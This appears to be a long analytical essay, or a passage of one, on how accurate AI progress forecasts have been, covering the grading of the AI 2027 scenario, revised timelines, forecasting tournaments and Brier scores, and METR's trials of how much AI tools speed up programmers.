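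*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026 by the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario with events. Kokotajlo founded the nonprofit to write the scenario. Overall, the paper found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

For a quantity that changes gradually, a grader can measure pace by comparing how long the scenario and the real world took to reach the same value. If the real value nine months after publication is the one that the scenario reached after six, the pace is 67%. The AI Futures Project had 15 such predictions, seven of them about computing power. Computing power would have dominated a simple average, so the project first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. This gave a pace between 58% and 66%, depending on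 the method. Combining the 15 predictions directly would have made the project's forecast look better, with a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

The categories differed widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- The length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph they had published, which contained an error.
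- The best score on a test of fixing software bugs rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount by the middle of 2025.
- AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was far behind.

The last item matters most for the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Part of the shortfall came from a mistake about the starting point. The AI Futures Project explained that when it published the scenario, it didn't know about a trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down, and that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By late 2025, AI was helping roughly as much as the project had thought it was in early 2025.

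The blog Second Thoughts fairly objected that AI's contribution to research was only 17% of the forecast, and that the 65% mostly reflected things that don't directly measure real-world ability, such as test scores and data centre construction. The scenario's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the forecast. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but a company can earn a lot from chatbots without automating any research.

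The scenario places the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If the rest of the scenario also ran at 65% of the predicted pace, the transition would happen 32 to 51 months after publication (21 and 33 divided by 0.65), between December 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it gave a later period, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

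### The later grades and the revised dates

By August 2026, the estimated pace had risen to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) included and how they combined them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise came from a change in the list of predictions. They removed older ones about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and the test scores had been one of the slow categories. They also started to grade AI's contribution to research inside companies separately from its contribution in public. The rise therefore doesn't show by itself that progress had caught up with the scenario.

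Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public issue, though they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured this poorly. They also judged that they had been wrong about China. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but they saw no sign of this.

Revenue has come closer to the scenario, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year before. Valuations were still well behind, with investors valuing Anthropic at $1.45 trillion as it prepared to go public.

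*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved the date earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would then be making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them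 now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably exist in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

If METR is right, people accused of exaggerating the speed of AI progress underestimated it on the measure they cared about most. However, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that OpenAI published richer data a few days later and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

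The strongest criticism of the scenario itself concerns the difference between tests and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their staff's use of AI. He concludes that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can reliably complete by a factor of more than 100. Naam acknowledges that the scenario predicted tasks in tests would be easier than real ones, by as much as a factor of ten, but this leaves most of the gap unexplained.

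The commentator TheZvi, who already expected fast progress, responded more moderately in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but put the chance of an AI that could replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Forecasters who move their dates by several years in response to one report may be learning quickly, or they may be giving too much weight to the latest result, as Wilbur Wright did after a bad season of glider tests.

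### The commercial interest in early dates

AI companies need enormous amounts of money, which can give their leaders a reason to state dates they don't believe. Barfield (2025) notes in *Startups and academics clash* that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off".

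The financial interest has grown since then. In late 2026, Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040*. A higher share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. But investors in a listed company can sue if they think executives misled them, which may encourage more cautious wording. Predicted dates could then seem more realistic even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

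One reply is that leaders who only wanted to sell shares would have little reason to say that their product is advancing too fast. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in favour of slowing the advance of models, and Altman said he agreed.

Kersting had answered this argument before the essay appeared. In his view, companies use talk of danger to attract attention and to present themselves as the only people who can be trusted with the technology. An industry-wide slowdown might also benefit the leading companies by holding back those trying to catch up. Neither point proves that the warnings are insincere. A real slowdown would cost the leading companies revenue, and someone may sincerely fear AGI and also believe it is close.

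Statements from before anyone had a financial interest are more useful. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's account of a *New York Times* report, Amodei told a friend in 2007 that the singularity would arrive by 2040. He was a doctoral student then and founded Anthropic fourteen years later. The story is second-hand, and friends' memories of old conversations can be unreliable. But if it's accurate, he expected transformative AI within his lifetime long before he could profit from saying so. His date was also considerably later than the ones he gives now, so his early belief can't account for all of his present optimism. Better information, money or the people around him could have changed his estimate.

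Kokotajlo's case is similar. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress, and OpenAI hired him about a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the forecast as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so this isn't an independent assessment. Kokotajlo held his views before OpenAI paid him, as the selection explanation predicts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, gave Barfield the same explanation for the difference between companies and academics.

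Kokotajlo's career also shows why public statements are a poor sample of what developers believe. While he worked at OpenAI he was less free to speculate in public, and his promised sequel didn't appear until after he left. Chief executives can give dates whenever they like, but employees who think those dates are too early or too late usually can't say so publicly.

### Too optimistic, but often less wrong

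80,000 Hours says AI company leaders have historically been too optimistic but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. Both can be true if other groups underestimated progress by more than the leaders overestimated it.

In 2022, the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later, they expected it in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI may already have been able to do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024. The 2022 forecast of about five years was therefore 2.5 to 5 times as long as the one or two years it took.

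More recent events fit the same pattern. TheZvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an independent AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5. Outsiders moved towards Anthropic's view after some of them saw its data, as would be expected if developers' early dates came from better information. But METR relied on Anthropic for access, and much of the acceleration it reported shows up in an index that Anthropic calculates itself.

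Developers' errors also depend on what they are predicting. Their forecasts of what a system could do, such as hold an educated conversation or help to prove new theorems, have held up fairly well since 2023. Their forecasts of how much work it would take over, such as most of the world's programming or a mid-level engineer's job, have tended to be too early. Clinical trial investigators were similarly better at predicting whether a treatment would work than when the trial would finish. Moving every developer's date later by the same amount would therefore improve some forecasts, such as Amodei's for AI writing 90% of code, and worsen others, such as Altman's for AI producing novel insights.

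## Forecasting contests on AI progress

In forecasting contests, unlike in most public predictions about AI, organisers set an exact question and a deadline, ask for numerical answers, and score every one. If people who know AI well tended to expect too much of it, their contest forecasts should have been too high, but many were too low. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so that safety measures lag behind.

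The results of forecasting contests are the best evidence against a general optimism bias in AI forecasting. How strongly they count against such a bias among AI developers depends on who took part and what the questions were about.

### How contests score a probability

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared error by which Benjamin and colleagues graded the clinical trial investigators. For a single forecast,

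Brier score = (p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In a 2022 forecasting contest, superforecasters and experts predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, so their Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95. The experts had given it 8.6%, so theirs is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score, but if AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored 0.001 and the experts 0.007. One question isn't enough to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters average 0.081 over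 many questions about real-world events, compared with 0.101 for the best language model in its sample.

The Brier score also penalizes forecasters who misstate their beliefs, a penalty that a chief executive who names a date in an interview doesn't face. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 90% to sound bold, they can expect a worse score of 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57.

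### Two contests from before ChatGPT

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, was then about 7%. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, almost what the entrants had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, they expected 57.1% for June 2022, and the best system scored 67.5%.

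The entrants' two big misses were both on language models, and they did better on the other two benchmarks. They slightly underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos and slightly overestimated it in classifying images altered to fool the system.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

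By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
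| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the experts were closer on every question. If the four questions were independent, the experts' forecasts would have assigned these results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' did. But the same advances in language models drove all four results, so the experts' real advantage was much smaller.

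It also probably rests on few people. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's questions about advanced AI and nine answered another.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which put them closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on green technology. For example, the experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines removed only 0.01 million.

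Surprisingly, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule either.

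Surveyed AI researchers have also been too pessimistic about some milestones. Those who expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027 set the date at least three years too late. But in the earlier count of milestones from the 2016 survey, as many predicted dates were too early as too late, so listing only the milestones that arrived early would be misleading.

The size of the errors can also be misleading. A forecast of 12.7% can be too high by at most 12.7 points, but too low by as many as 87.3. Contest organisers tend to choose tests on which current systems do badly, because forecasts are of little use for tests that AI has already mastered. Large errors on such tests will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if forecasters have no general tendency to underestimate progress.

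### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its followers to forecast how AI would progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 421 people took part. Of these, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of that group had five years or less. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their expectations, if not their jobs, resembled those of the people AI companies are thought to attract.

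| Question | Value when the survey opened or soon after | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
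| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark, so these forecasters' confidence was roughly justified.

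The forecasters' accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, when people slightly overreacted to the news. The overall median was accurate because it combined the two groups.

The forecasters' one overestimate, a score of 88% on SWE-bench, may have come from flaws in the benchmark. Epoch AI thought that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed and found the miss puzzling. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected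 correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored only about 84%, so 88% may have been out of reach.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some participants had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. Others said the tasks were hard but didn't look at how quickly scores had been rising.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. If early timelines made people overestimate everything about AI, the group expecting HLMI by 2030 should have overshot on most of the benchmarks. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

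### The standing panel and its misses

The Forecasting Research Institute has polled a panel of experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members, who come from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organisations. Part of their pay depends on how accurate their forecasts are.

Late in 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

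The experts' forecast was too low, but the miss was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. The benchmark's organisers replace its problems over time, and GPT-5.2 was scored on those from the third quarter of 2025. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the experts' forecast amounted to about two. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a system able to solve anywhere from about 12% to 62% of similar ones could plausibly have solved five.

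The question also counts the best result by any model on any set, so the 33% will stand even if future sets prove harder and scores on them are lower. Taking the highest of many noisy scores overstates AI's ability, as in the optimizer's curse. A careful forecaster should still have allowed for this, since the question was about the highest score.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and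 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

The experts' forecast was close to the long-run trend. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is one doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019 for the length of tasks that models complete half the time. The forecast was too low because progress had become faster than that average. Some forecasters who allowed for faster progress still fell short. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, a forecaster describes expecting a horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of that year, when the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. A month later, the forecaster thought this had been too cautious.

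The panel's later dates look cautious too. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3 hours and 6 minutes, so at one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in early 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they hadn't worked out what the trend implied.

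Superforecasters as a group gave AI almost no chance of winning an olympiad gold medal in 2022, but they now often expect faster progress than the experts do. The individuals may be different, but the shift suggests that skilled generalists have learned from the earlier misses.

### Whether people at AI companies did better

These results don't directly test AI developers, because few of the participants worked at AI companies and the published scores don't separate those who did. The tournament's report compares superforecasters, experts in each subject and the public. Epoch AI compares the AI Digest participants by timeline, not by employer.

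The standing panel comes closest to providing the comparison. Murphy and colleagues looked for industry experts among people who had contributed to leading AI models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. This group matches AI developers much better than the broad "industry" category in surveys of published researchers. However, only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list (about 3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with between 8% and 11% of those on the lists of computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Staff with the most unusual views or the strictest confidentiality rules may be missing.

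Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of industry experts and those of the other three expert groups, and these differences were rarely statistically significant. That counts against the idea that everyone who works at an AI company expects far faster progress than everyone else. However, 57 people are too few to rule out a moderate gap. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as more questions reach their deadlines.

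Individual results give limited evidence of what such a comparison might find. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the ranks of three of the project's staff among 413 scored participants in the AI Digest survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, 41st. All three placed in the top 10%, but the project named only people who had agreed to share their results, and people with poor scores had less reason to agree.

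Their mistakes leaned in the direction you would expect from optimism bias. Vollmer's worst question relative to other participants was SWE-bench Verified, and the other two did worst on RE-Bench. On those questions, all three expected faster progress than occurred. But they did particularly well on Cybench, where most people expected too little progress, and on public concern, which most people overestimated. People with early timelines can evidently still forecast the next year of AI progress well.

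If company staff proved more accurate, the reason might be inside information rather than better judgement. Someone who has seen an unreleased model's test results already knows part of the answer to a question about next year's best public score. To separate the two, organisers could compare employees' forecasts about their own company's models with their forecasts about rivals' models.

### Test scores and practical use

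Many people reconcile the contest results with the long list of failed predictions by arguing that people underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate what it will do in practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a version of this argument, saying that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI quotes him and thinks the AI Digest results largely support his claim.

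Revenue is the clearest evidence against the second half. The AI Digest participants were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, yet they expected the three companies' annualised revenue to be only $16 billion by the end of 2025, when it was actually $30.4 billion.

An out-of-date starting figure explains part of that miss. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

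By contrast, participants overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. Some thought AI would disrupt the job market enough to alarm people. The overestimate fits the idea that people close to a technology exaggerate how much everyone else will notice it, but a lack of public alarm doesn't mean that few people use AI.

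Survey participants also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than answering 50% each time. Many participants had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with only basic scientific training. They were also predicting a company's decision, which depends on more than what the models can do.

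It is too early to check forecasts of AI use at work, including the expert panel's median of 18% of American working hours by 2030. As with revenue, the experts may have started from too low a figure. The survey gave them a baseline of about 2%, but a revised version of the underlying research put the share between 1.6% and 6.6% in late 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Starting from that midpoint, an expert who expected ninefold growth would have answered 37% instead of 18%. Practical use is hard to measure, unlike test scores, which are public and exact, so forecasters often have to estimate its current level before predicting its growth.

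The contests therefore support half of the popular view. Forecasters have often underestimated AI's results on tests, but on practical questions they have erred in both directions. The contests have also so far scored few forecasts of the kind that company leaders got wrong, such as when AI will do an engineer's job or write most of the world's code. Revenue growth doesn't show whether AI has reached that point, because customers can double their spending on AI without handing any whole job over to it. AI Digest's survey for 2026 comes closer to testing such forecasts because it includes questions about uplift, meaning how much AI increases people's output, as well as benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

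### What accurate short-range forecasts imply for AGI

The AI Digest participants' benchmark forecasts were about right, and those who expected HLMI later did just as well as the others. The median date for HLMI was 2030, and the AI Futures Project observed that, taken naively, the results suggest AI is on track for that date, but the same reasoning would also support the later dates.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Much of their disagreement is about how much can be inferred from benchmarks. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while researchers at an AI company work on many things at once in millions of lines of code. Someone who thinks this difference is minor will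 treat a high score as a sign that AI can soon automate research, but a person who thinks it is large can predict the same score and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants who were more accurate on the questions with known answers didn't hold consistently different views about long-run risks, including those from AI. One unresolved question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. Even the experts' figure is far below the probability that most company leaders' predicted dates would imply, so the outcome will test a disagreement that benchmark scores haven't settled.

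## Experiments on how well people judge AI's help with their work

People may misjudge how much AI helps them now, as well as what it will do later. This matters for timelines because many forecasts start from this current help, called uplift, and forecasters often learn about it by asking people. The AI Futures Project, for example, started its scenario from an uplift estimate for early 2025 that was too high.

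METR (2026) ran a three-person game about working with models whose time horizon was 17 times that of models from February 2026. If such models tripled the players' productivity, speed would rise with the time horizon to the power of 0.39, so each doubling of the horizon would make people about 31% faster. The tripling is a subjective estimate, and any error in it would carry over into a forecast that used this relationship.

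### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared programmers' impressions of AI with the time they actually took. Sixteen programmers each worked on an open-source project they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task, so nobody could save the easy tasks for one condition. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

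Becker and colleagues wanted to know the percentage change in completion time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI forbidden] − 1

E stands for the expected, or average, time. A value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI, and +100% would mean that they took twice as long. Dividing the raw averages gives +34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

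log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the programmer's own prediction for the task without AI, and ε is random variation. The term e^β is then the ratio of times for two tasks that looked equally hard in advance, and S = e^β − 1. The answer was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had slowed the programmers down.

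| Who estimated | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The programmers, before each task | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The programmers, after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The evidence that the programmers overestimated AI's help is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. With only 16 programmers, the true effect on their speed could have been close to zero, and one way of calculating the confidence interval made it somewhat wider. But even if AI had added only 2% to their time, the programmers would have overestimated its benefit by 22 percentage points, because they believed it had saved them 20%.

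Some of the trial's machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, which makes them the group most relevant to the question of AI developers' bias. The rest were academics. As a group, the machine-learning experts overestimated AI's help by more than the programmers did, but by no more than the economists, who were mostly academics and doctoral students. If building AI made people unusually optimistic about it, the machine-learning experts should have predicted a larger saving than the economists. However, the averages don't separate company staff from academics, so they could hide a difference between the two.

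The experts also had a small financial reason to be accurate. Becker and colleagues offered most of them up to $50, minus a penalty based on the square of their error. An expert who predicted that AI would reduce the time needed by 38% would have received about $20. A desire to sell AI can't explain why economists and open-source programmers overestimated its usefulness, though it may explain why some company leaders exaggerate it.

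### What the programmers got right, and why they missed the slowdown

The programmers could still tell which tasks AI would help with most. On tasks where they had predicted savings of at least a third, AI didn't slow them down, and the slowdown grew steadily as the predicted saving fell. Their predicted and actual times also correlated, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. Like the students who predicted when they would hand in their theses, they judged the relative size of their tasks fairly well but were too optimistic on average.

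The slowdown is surprising because a programmer who noticed that AI was wasting time could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore think that overoptimism about AI helped cause the slowdown. They also found evidence for four other causes: the programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and much of its output wasn't good enough. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In screen recordings of tasks with AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

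Some participants said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Or they may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier, which would explain why they kept using the tool but not why they thought it had saved time.

The estimate after the study was also hard to make from memory, because each programmer gave one overall figure for weeks of work and had never done the same task both with and without AI. Better records might have corrected the estimate. Practice might also have helped, although the evidence for this weakened after publication. The only programmer recorded as having more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor had worked about 25% faster with AI. A second programmer, whom AI had slowed down, then told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for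 over 100 hours. Including him brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or in code they didn't know, and they were careful not to claim that it slowed programmers in general.

### The follow-up, and the people who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, it cut them by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

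The true savings were probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. More programmers now refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

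Withholding tasks can have a large effect on a trial's result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save one hour on each of the first five tasks and five hours on each of the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI would save 30% of the time. If the programmer submits only the first five, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

This argument relies on programmers knowing which tasks AI helps with, which they judged correctly in 2025. They don't also have to be right about how much it helps, so the claim of 20 hours against two could be badly exaggerated and the task would still have biased the result.

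Another problem was that some programmers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and estimated the time saving at 6% for the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by an hour or more, and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample that AI had helped most. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and didn't offer the result as a best guess. The true saving could still be above 20% if the missing tasks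 were unlike any in the sample.

The slowdown of early 2025 therefore no longer describes how AI tools affect programmers. METR thinks the tools probably speed up their users now. People could still overestimate the help, because someone whose work goes 20% faster can believe it goes three times as fast.

### Value and speed

Part of the difficulty is that "how much does AI help you?" has several correct answers. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift:

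- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI would take without it than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose to do now that they have AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their total output has become, allowing for the change in what they do.

METR gives an example of how far these can differ. A researcher spends 10% of the week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the other 90%. Without AI, the same output would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast on the new tasks. But if the website is a minor convenience that nobody would have built by hand, the uplift on the old tasks is exactly 1, and the week's work may be hardly more valuable than before.

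Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model someone who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce as much value as possible. In their model, the uplift in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it ignores the useful new things people can do, and uplift on new tasks is too high because people do more of whatever AI has made quicker. Cunningham and Whitfill call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has made them quick to produce.

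For a company trying to speed up AI research, value is the better measure, although it is still only a proxy for faster progress. In the example, a person would be correct to report being 3.9 times as fast, but a forecaster would be wrong to read that figure as 3.9 times as much research.

### What 349 technical workers believe

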